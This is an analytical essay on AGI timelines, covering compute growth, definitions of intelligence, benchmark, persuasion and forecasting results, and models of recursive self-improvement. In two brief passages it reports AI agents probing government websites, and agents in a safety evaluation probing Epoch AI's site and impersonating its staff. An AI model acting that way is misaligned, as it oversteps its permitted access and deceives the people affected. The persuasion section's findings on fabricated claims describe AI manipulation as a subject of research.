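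### Why the yearly chance of AGI could fall

Nobody knows how much training compute AGI would require, or whether more compute would be enough to produce it. The plausible range covers many factors of ten, so increasing compute is like searching through that range. Five years of fivefold annual growth would cover 3.5 factors of ten, compared with only 0.9 at 1.5-fold annual growth. *Slowdown After 2028* projects a rate close to the slower one, with growth falling from 3.55-fold a year to a pace three or four times slower on a logarithmic scale.

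Suppose the computing power needed for AGI is equally likely to fall anywhere within the next 12 factors of ten. Starting at the end of 2026, five years of fast growth would give AGI a 29% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, or nearly 6 percentage points a year. If growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the chance would rise by only about 1.5 points a year, so another 29 points would take twenty years. The total would be just under 60% by the end of 2051, with the remaining 40% or so falling later. A forecaster can therefore consistently think that AGI will come either by the early 2030s or much later.

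Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), the best-known forecast of this kind, estimates the compute needed to train a transformative system, meaning one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her comparisons ranged from the computation one human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, to that performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford each year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and rising budgets. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the range that a developer could afford by then. Cotra assumed that spending on one training run would level off at about 1% of American GDP, so her probabilities rise more slowly after that point and extend to much later dates.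 In 2022 she moved her median from around 2050 to about 2040.

Models trained since then have ruled out the lowest requirements. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022 and that xAI trained Grok 3 with about 3 × 10²⁶ in 2024, and neither was transformative in Cotra's sense. But much of the range remains possible. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, which is almost 12 factors of ten below Cotra's highest figure. The method can't show whether the high figures are realistic, because evolution may be a poor guide to what engineers need.

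The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, bases its forecasts on time horizons rather than comparisons with the brain. Its first milestone, the "Automated Coder", is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo changed his date partly because he now thinks a time horizon of one year at 80% reliability would be enough, rather than three years, as he previously thought.

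That change removes about 1.6 doublings, which take six months at the current pace. But if doubling times lengthened in proportion to a slowdown in compute growth from fivefold to 1.5-fold, each doubling would take about 16 months, and the same change would save more than two years. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore spreads the forecast over a few years if the requirement is low and over decades if it is high.

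Forecasts from the expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute do not seem to depend mainly on growth in computing power. The panel's answers imply an average chance of AGI of about 1.5 percentage points a year until 2039, 1.8 from then until 2050, and 1.3 from 2050 to 2065. If most of the panel thought AGI depended mainly on growth in computing power, the yearly chance should be highest in the next few years, before that growth slows. Many members may think that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, which could come in any decade.

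### Would progress slow as much as compute?

Whitfill and colleagues think it would. In their model, a model's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. With growth measured in doublings per year, the model reduces to two equations:

*growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)*

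*growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute*

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more compute, λ is how much additional experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

Slower growth in compute can delay AI milestones by years. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued. Higher targets are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown.

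To test the first equation, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within families and benchmarks, although the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. But this comparison doesn't test the more disputed second equation. The acceleration since 2024 also fits the model poorly, because the doubling time fell from seven months to about four while compute grew at roughly its old rate.

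A LessWrong commentary, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, gives a more optimistic estimate. It assumes that even if AI investment stops growing as a share of GDP, algorithms will keep improving about threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold. Together, these improvements would still multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by ten every 1.6 years.

The two views differ mainly over whether algorithmic progress needs ever more compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year however much compute grows, a slowdown in compute growth from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year cuts the growth of effective compute by a little under half. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the cut is about three-quarters. Past data can't easily show which view is right, because compute and algorithms have always improved together. AI that did the research itself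 could also keep algorithms improving, but Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen.

Existing computing capacity would also remain in use. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was new. If companies repeated that year's spending annually, with chips improving 49% a year and none wearing out, the stock would double in the first year and grow nearly sixfold in three. Even if the stock stopped growing, researchers could keep using it to train new models and run experiments. For these reasons, Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, though it thinks compute cannot keep growing at its present rate unless the economy is transformed.

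Toby Ord calculates that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That increase would take under nine years if compute grew fivefold a year, and 34 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year. Capabilities may improve faster than this suggests, since small reductions in error have accompanied large gains in what models can do. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says that training, practice on tasks and longer reasoning each follow their own pattern, and that nobody knows whether developers will find another good way to use more compute.

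### Pauses and political limits

Companies or governments could also slow AI deliberately. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold until August 28. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after its agents probed government websites. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for industry-wide and international coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should pace development. But the American president, Donald Trump, promised never to "stifle" AI.

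The interruptions seem to have been short. Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, and its third-quarter figures show no drop in spending on compute. But the reasons for pausing remain. In October, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

A two-week pause would hardly affect a forecast for 2045. A treaty that banned large training runs for ten years could delay AGI by up to a decade, but perhaps by much less if companies kept building data centers and improving algorithms, because they would then resume with far more compute. The effects of rules that discouraged investment in chips and power plants would be harder to reverse, because construction would have to restart as well.

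Many forecasts leave such decisions out. Whitfill and colleagues model the effect of spending plans but not of laws. Grace, Stewart and colleagues told the AI researchers in their survey to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, which some respondents may have taken to exclude a ban. *AI in 2030* does list tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for departing from the trend. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of a long halt should lower any estimate that ignores one. For example, a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 would fall to 40% if a halt ruled out AGI by then.

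### Telling a plateau from continued progress

Slower growth in compute would separate its effect from that of better algorithms. If training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year after 2030 and Whitfill and colleagues are right, a four-month doubling time for time horizons would lengthen to about 16 months within a few years. If the doubling time instead stayed below six months on a new set of much longer tasks, progress in algorithms would evidently not depend on rapidly growing compute. A doubling time of several years would suggest a plateau.

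Falling prices would be weaker evidence, because they can keep falling after the best models stop improving, as developers find cheaper ways to do what AI can already do. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Giving each year's best model the same unfamiliar jobs, such as running a project for several months, with a fixed budget for compute would be more informative. If success rates stayed flat for three or four years while developers were free to train and kept spending, forecasters should move probability from the 2030s to much later dates. The same results during a training ban or an investment slump would justify a smaller change, since they would be weak evidence of what developers could achieve once training resumed.

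## What is general intelligence, and how much can more of it achieve?

Even if AI keeps improving, what it can do in the 2040s depends on how general the improvement is. A system that gets better at everything at once could take over work its developers never prepared it for, while one that gets better only at what they train it to do would take over work one field at a time. The effects also depend on how much extra intelligence achieves in each field, since even a brilliant chemist has to wait for an experiment to finish.

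### Four ideas of what intelligence is

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a very broad definition in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a sum over all the environments a computer could simulate:

*intelligence = sum of (2⁻ᴷ × expected reward in the environment)*

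Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. But the definition depends only on performance, so a large enough bundle of separate skills would qualify as general intelligence. On this view, developers who keep adding tasks to training should see broad, gradual gains, and by the 2040s few gaps might remain.

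François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it needed. Of two beginners, one who plays chess well after 50 games is more intelligent in this sense than one who needs 5,000. If AI remains inefficient at learning, the systems of the 2040s could be excellent at established occupations and still need expensive retraining whenever the work changes.

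Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, a learned internal simulation that predicts the consequences of actions. He thinks text leaves out too much of what people and animals learn by watching and moving. If he is right, language models will level off well below human ability at planning and physical work, and progress in the 2040s, especially in robotics, will depend on a different design.

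Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in a 2019 essay that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 2025, he and David Silver argued that AI agents should learn mainly from their own long streams of experience, because human data limits them to what people already know. They would expect the best systems of the 2040s to keep learning throughout their use and to know things no person taught them.

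Others doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the common picture of a ladder from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. The writer Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* goes further and compares large models to libraries and markets rather than to developing agents.

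*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay published on LessWrong in 2026, replies that things with many dimensions can still be ranked if the dimensions correlate. For example, people outperform mice at most mental tasks. Models' scores on different AI benchmarks correlate, which is why Epoch AI can combine them into one index. But developers train each new model with more compute and on more kinds of task, which would raise all the scores together even if the skills were separate. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for a single general ability.

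### Uneven skills and learning on the job

AI's abilities are uneven by human standards. The models with the highest benchmark scores still failed Epoch AI's test of office work. People who pass a difficult exam usually have many abilities that the exam doesn't cover. The University of Sydney (2026) argues that we can't assume the same of AI, because a model that passes a law exam may be unable to counsel a nervous client. Some of the unevenness comes from training, which works best on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

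People and AI systems also differ in sample efficiency, or how much they learn from each example. A thirteen-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The comparison is not entirely fair, because children also learn by seeing and touching, and evolution shaped their brains. But the gap is large enough to matter wherever data is scarce. For example, developers can train models on billions of lines of public code, but they have few detailed records of how someone ran a hospital through a crisis.

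Most current models also stop learning when training ends. A model can use its current conversation and any saved notes, but its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same. Updating the weights during use could fix this, but new training can erase old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

AI that learned continually could have very large effects by the 2040s. A company could run a million copies in different workplaces and combine what they learned, which no human workforce can do. If developers don't achieve continual learning, AI could still automate a great deal of work, but people would have to keep collecting data and retraining models for each kind.

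### What recent results show

The most direct recent test of learning in unfamiliar situations is a benchmark from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game, but the best AI score in March 2026 was about 0.5%.

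By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

The difference between the scores comes largely from memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with OpenAI's context management, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). News outlets widely compared that model's official score of 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but the two figures come from different setups.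 The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% measures progress more fairly, though 99.9% better indicates what the product can do.

The foundation also found that, with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, but that prediction failed within six months.

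This result weakens the claim that language models can't learn efficiently in new situations, but it doesn't fully meet Chollet's definition. The count of actions excludes what Astra learned in training, which may have included many similar puzzles. Astra's best run was also expensive, at about $18,800, enough to pay the human testers for nearly 1,500 attempts, before bonuses.

The games are also partly relevant to LeCun's argument. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan, so it evidently built some kind of world model. When researchers let it run code, it wrote small programs that simulated a game and checked their predictions against what happened. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a language model's success at them is little evidence that it can predict how a wet towel will fold.

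Sutton's view remains mostly untested, because Astra kept its notes for one game and its weights did not change. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached it.

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, close to the 97.6% on Epoch AI's corrected set of 43 problems. OpenAI also claims that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network where removing a single link never disconnects anything, some collection of loops covers each link exactly twice.

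A correct proof of an open conjecture can't be a copy of one in the training data, so it is strong evidence against the idea that language models only repeat what people have written. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because mathematics is unusually suitable for training. Proofs can be checked step by step, unlike the work done in most jobs.

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) predicted that AI would reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. The first part is coming true early. Epoch AI's test of office work supports the second so far, though three years remain. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, also thinks current systems are not technically on track to reach general intelligence. No result yet settles that claim,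 because none of these tests required an AI system to learn an unfamiliar occupation over months.

### Why more intelligence might not achieve more

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a useful way to think about the second question in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists define the marginal return to labor as how much more a business produces with one more worker and everything else unchanged. Amodei applies the idea to intelligence and asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and how quickly. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and would gain little by hiring more pilots.

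He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, and lists what would still hold it back:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells divide and machines run at their own pace, however fast anyone thinks about them.
- **Need for data.** A physicist can't choose between two theories if no experiment has tested where they differ.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better model would predict them only slightly further ahead.
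- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need for consent can all delay a useful invention.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to get around most of these limits over time, for instance by designing faster experiments. He therefore predicts that the transformation will be neither overnight nor slow. In biology, he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, about ten times today's pace. This forecast assumes that better ideas can greatly reduce waiting.

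Returns can also diminish because people are already close to the best possible performance. A superintelligent machine can't beat a careful adult at tic-tac-toe, since perfect play always gives at least a draw. Chollet, quoted in Asia Times, compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball, where further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. He was describing intelligence itself, and machines could still have other advantages, such as speed.

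The opposite view is that people are far below the limits of performance on most tasks. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that small intellectual advantages bring large practical ones and quickly compound. Chess supports this view for at least one task. Computers first beat the world champion in 1997, and the best programs can now win with a handicap equivalent to 2.4 pawns, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. The best human players were much further from perfect play than anyone could have measured before computers overtook them.

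People are probably closer to the ceiling on some tasks than on others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that people were close to it at forecasting geopolitical events and at persuading others to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at either task. Both predictions are specific enough to check, and researchers published evidence on each in 2026.

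### Persuasion

In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether AI could out-persuade skilled people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

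To find human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The persuaders had strong incentives, including £1,000 for the best in each expert group.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude | AI's lead |
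|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The shifts are relative to the control group. The coached debaters had practiced against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, but this barely helped. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

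The AI won mostly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Accuracy mattered less, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

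The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These results refute the general claim that AI can't meaningfully beat trained people at persuasion, at least in text. They don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy doesn't fit that description, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is at most a mild example. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, although the human effect was no longer detectable by then.

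The experiment with limited AI is the most informative for the years after 2035. Per word, the AI was no better than a coached debater, as one would expect if people's arguments were already near the highest possible quality. Its advantage came from speed and volume. So a person's best performance may be close to the limit for a single short message but far from it for a whole conversation. Smarter models might add little to persuasion, while cheaper ones could hold many more conversations.

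### Forecasting

AI is quickly catching up with skilled forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters still led bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus by 20 points in head-to-head scoring in spring 2025, and their lead had not been shrinking. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that leading models seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but were still significantly worse than superforecasters. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

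In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

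There are good reasons to discount the July result somewhat. Superforecasters last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on later ones. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *Not So Fast* that AI is being measured against a fixed human baseline. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the institute accepts that its estimate gets less reliable with time.

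Another problem is that forecasters are given the market's current price on questions taken from prediction markets. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price by August, after allowing for the number of tests. A system can therefore match the superforecasters on these questions by staying close to the price, which demonstrates little skill of its own.

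Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, since the evidence shows AI roughly equal to people rather than meaningfully ahead. It looks less secure than it did in 2025, when people were still ahead. These contests also don't compare AI alone with a skilled team that uses AI, which is closer to the comparison in their prediction. AI is weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still consider it worse than top superforecasters at these questions. Decisions often depend on them.

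Whether AI will now go far beyond people depends on how predictable the world is. Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of forecasting, thinks there is little room left for AI to improve on people. The study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat guessing 50% for everything by about three times as much as the markets beat it in sports.

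The same essay uses loose analogies with past improvements in forecasting and chess to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. It estimates that when a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would, on average, have given it between 54% and 62%. These rough estimates show how AI could beat every human forecaster and still be unsure about most important events. A small edge can still be valuable to someone who makes thousands of decisions.

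Narayanan and Kapoor's critics think that such ceilings don't matter, even if they are real. The AI Futures Project argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overturn most claims about what it can't do. But self-improvement could only remove limits that come from the AI system, and perhaps some that come from missing data. It could not remove limits that come from the task, such as the unpredictability of an event.

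### A drug discovered in an instant

Medicine shows how these limits combine. Suppose it takes 5 years to discover a promising drug and 8 more to test it and get it approved, or 13 years in all. If AI speeds up only the discovery, then

*total time = 5 ÷ speed-up + 8*

AI that made discovery ten times faster would cut the total time to develop a drug to 8.5 years, and AI that made discovery instant would save only another six months. More intelligence helps a lot at first and then hardly at all, because drugs still have to be tested in patients. If AI that made discovery instant arrived in 2035, its first drugs would reach ordinary patients in 2043.

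But AI could also choose better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials now fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before. A forecast based only on the 8-year wait would miss this gain.

Better drugs can also make trials smaller, and so faster to recruit for. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. A smaller trial helps less when the disease develops slowly, since finding out whether a drug prevents dementia for five years takes at least five years. Regulators could accept earlier signs of success, such as a change in a blood test, but they would first need evidence that those signs reliably predict better health.

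Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a similar answer about a real project. An AI forecasting system was asked whether a new philanthropic effort would help halve respiratory infections in the United States by 2040, and it estimated a 7% chance. Its reasons included the 200 or more viruses that cause colds, the time needed for trials and approval, and people's reluctance to use a daily nasal spray against a mild illness. Only the first is mainly a scientific problem. The system also assumed no transformative acceleration from AI, so its estimate is not evidence of how much such acceleration would help.

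Forecasts for 2040 and 2060 should therefore expect different effects from the same AI. In the example, AI that arrived in 2035 would hardly have changed medicine by 2040, but by 2060 there would have been time for three rounds of discovery and testing, each building on the results of the last.

### Tests that would separate the views

Researchers could test whether AI has a general ability or a collection of separate skills by training a model heavily in a few fields, such as mathematics and programming, and measuring how much it improves in others. If it improved nearly as much at negotiation and project management, the skills would share a common basis. If it did not improve at them, the forecast for the 2040s should depend on which kinds of work developers choose to train for and can collect data on.

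Testing Chollet's and Sutton's ideas would take longer. Researchers could put a finished model into several unfamiliar jobs for six months, with no more guidance than a new employee gets and no extra training by its developer. A model that improved as fast as the employees would remove one of the main remaining objections to AGI. If it improved only when its developer retrained it, automation would probably continue one occupation at a time. LeCun's view would lose much of its support if a system built around a language model learned new physical tasks as quickly as people do.

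Repeating the persuasion experiment with each new generation of models, under the same limits on length and speed, would help measure the returns to intelligence. If the models of 2030 beat coached debaters by several points under those limits, people were not near the ceiling for persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should give a fairer comparison. A forecasting contest between AI alone and people using AI would test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more directly, especially on questions that take more than a year to resolve.

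In medicine, the figures to follow are the share of AI-designed drugs that pass human trials and the time from first human dose to approval. If the success rate rose well above one in ten by the early 2030s, even a forecaster who expects trials to stay slow should expect many more new medicines in the 2040s. If both figures hardly changed while AI kept getting better at chemistry, a lack of intelligence would no longer be limiting progress in medicine.

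## Would automated AI research speed up progress?

Extra intelligence could matter most in AI research, because better AI could build still better AI, a feedback loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the loop is strong enough, progress will keep accelerating even if nobody adds chips or people. If it is weak, AI will make research faster, but the pace will still depend on how quickly companies can add chips and people.

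Automating all AI research would not guarantee acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as chips and human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less.

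### How the loop works

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 for technology in general. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so only software can improve, and let A be software efficiency, or how much work those chips can do. Then

*growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)*

R is the amount of research. λ measures the gain from parallel effort and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about half. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about a quarter, unless research effort grows.

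When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, the total time for all doublings is finite, at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. Swapping the two values makes each doubling take 1.15 times as long as the previous one.

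| If the first doubling takes one year | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the second doubling | 0.87 years | 1.15 years |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 3.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Time for unlimited doublings | 7.7 years | No limit |

AI does all the research in both cases. Even in the second, software becomes a thousand times more efficient within 20 years, so a feedback loop that weakens over time can still produce a lot of progress.

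### Why an acceleration would end

The equation produces infinite efficiency within eight years, but this is not a forecast, and Toby Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he discusses two kinds of limit that would end the acceleration.

One is a ceiling on performance. A fixed set of chips can do only so many operations a second, and even the best possible algorithm needs some of them. Training data may also lack information that no amount of thinking could supply. If software could become only a thousand times more efficient, the gains in the first worked case would run out in under six years.

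The other is a minimum generation time, Ord's term for how long one trip around the loop takes. A new model has to finish training before it can help build its successor, and according to Chan and colleagues, training runs can currently take three months or more. Ord proves that growth can't become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If each generation took at least three months and at best doubled efficiency, the acceleration in the first case would stop after ten doublings. Efficiency would then grow at a steady 16-fold a year until it approached the ceiling.

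Some improvements have much shorter loops. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. He also notes that the usual model describes growth in the amount of AI labor, not in its intelligence. It may therefore understate what is possible, since AI researchers could work to increase both.

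### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists usually combine the two parameters into one number, λ/β, called the returns to research effort. This is how many times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates after full automation if the returns exceed 1. They are 1.5 in the first worked case and 0.67 in the second.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity had fallen in fields from farming to drug development. Keeping computer chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But that is only about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period. This implies returns of about 5, well above the threshold. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without preventing acceleration, provided each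 one is valuable enough.

For software, the estimates are closer to 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his own estimates with those of Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
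| Tadepalli | AI running and training costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The evidence for this is weaker than the length of the table suggests, because Tom Davidson co-wrote two of the estimates and is one of Chan's co-authors, and all the data come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

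A small change in one input can also move the result across the threshold. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency (2.5-fold a year, by his estimate) by the growth rate of research staff (about 2.4-fold). The four efficiency estimates he combines range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Used separately, they would give returns from 0.1 to 1.4.

The lowest estimate is low because, in their analysis, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most gains in training efficiency depended on scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and attributed 2,700-fold of it to changes whose benefit depends on scale and only 2.6-fold to changes whose benefit does not. If they are right, much of what looks like progress in software happened because developers kept adding hardware, and it would be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

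### When AI can do only part of the research

In the simple model, enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

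Progress accelerates only if AI capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labor doesn't grow. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the limit.

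The capability estimate depends on a long chain of assumptions. It uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the 96 tasks behind them to infer that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Those tasks may not represent AI research well, particularly the work of deciding what to study.

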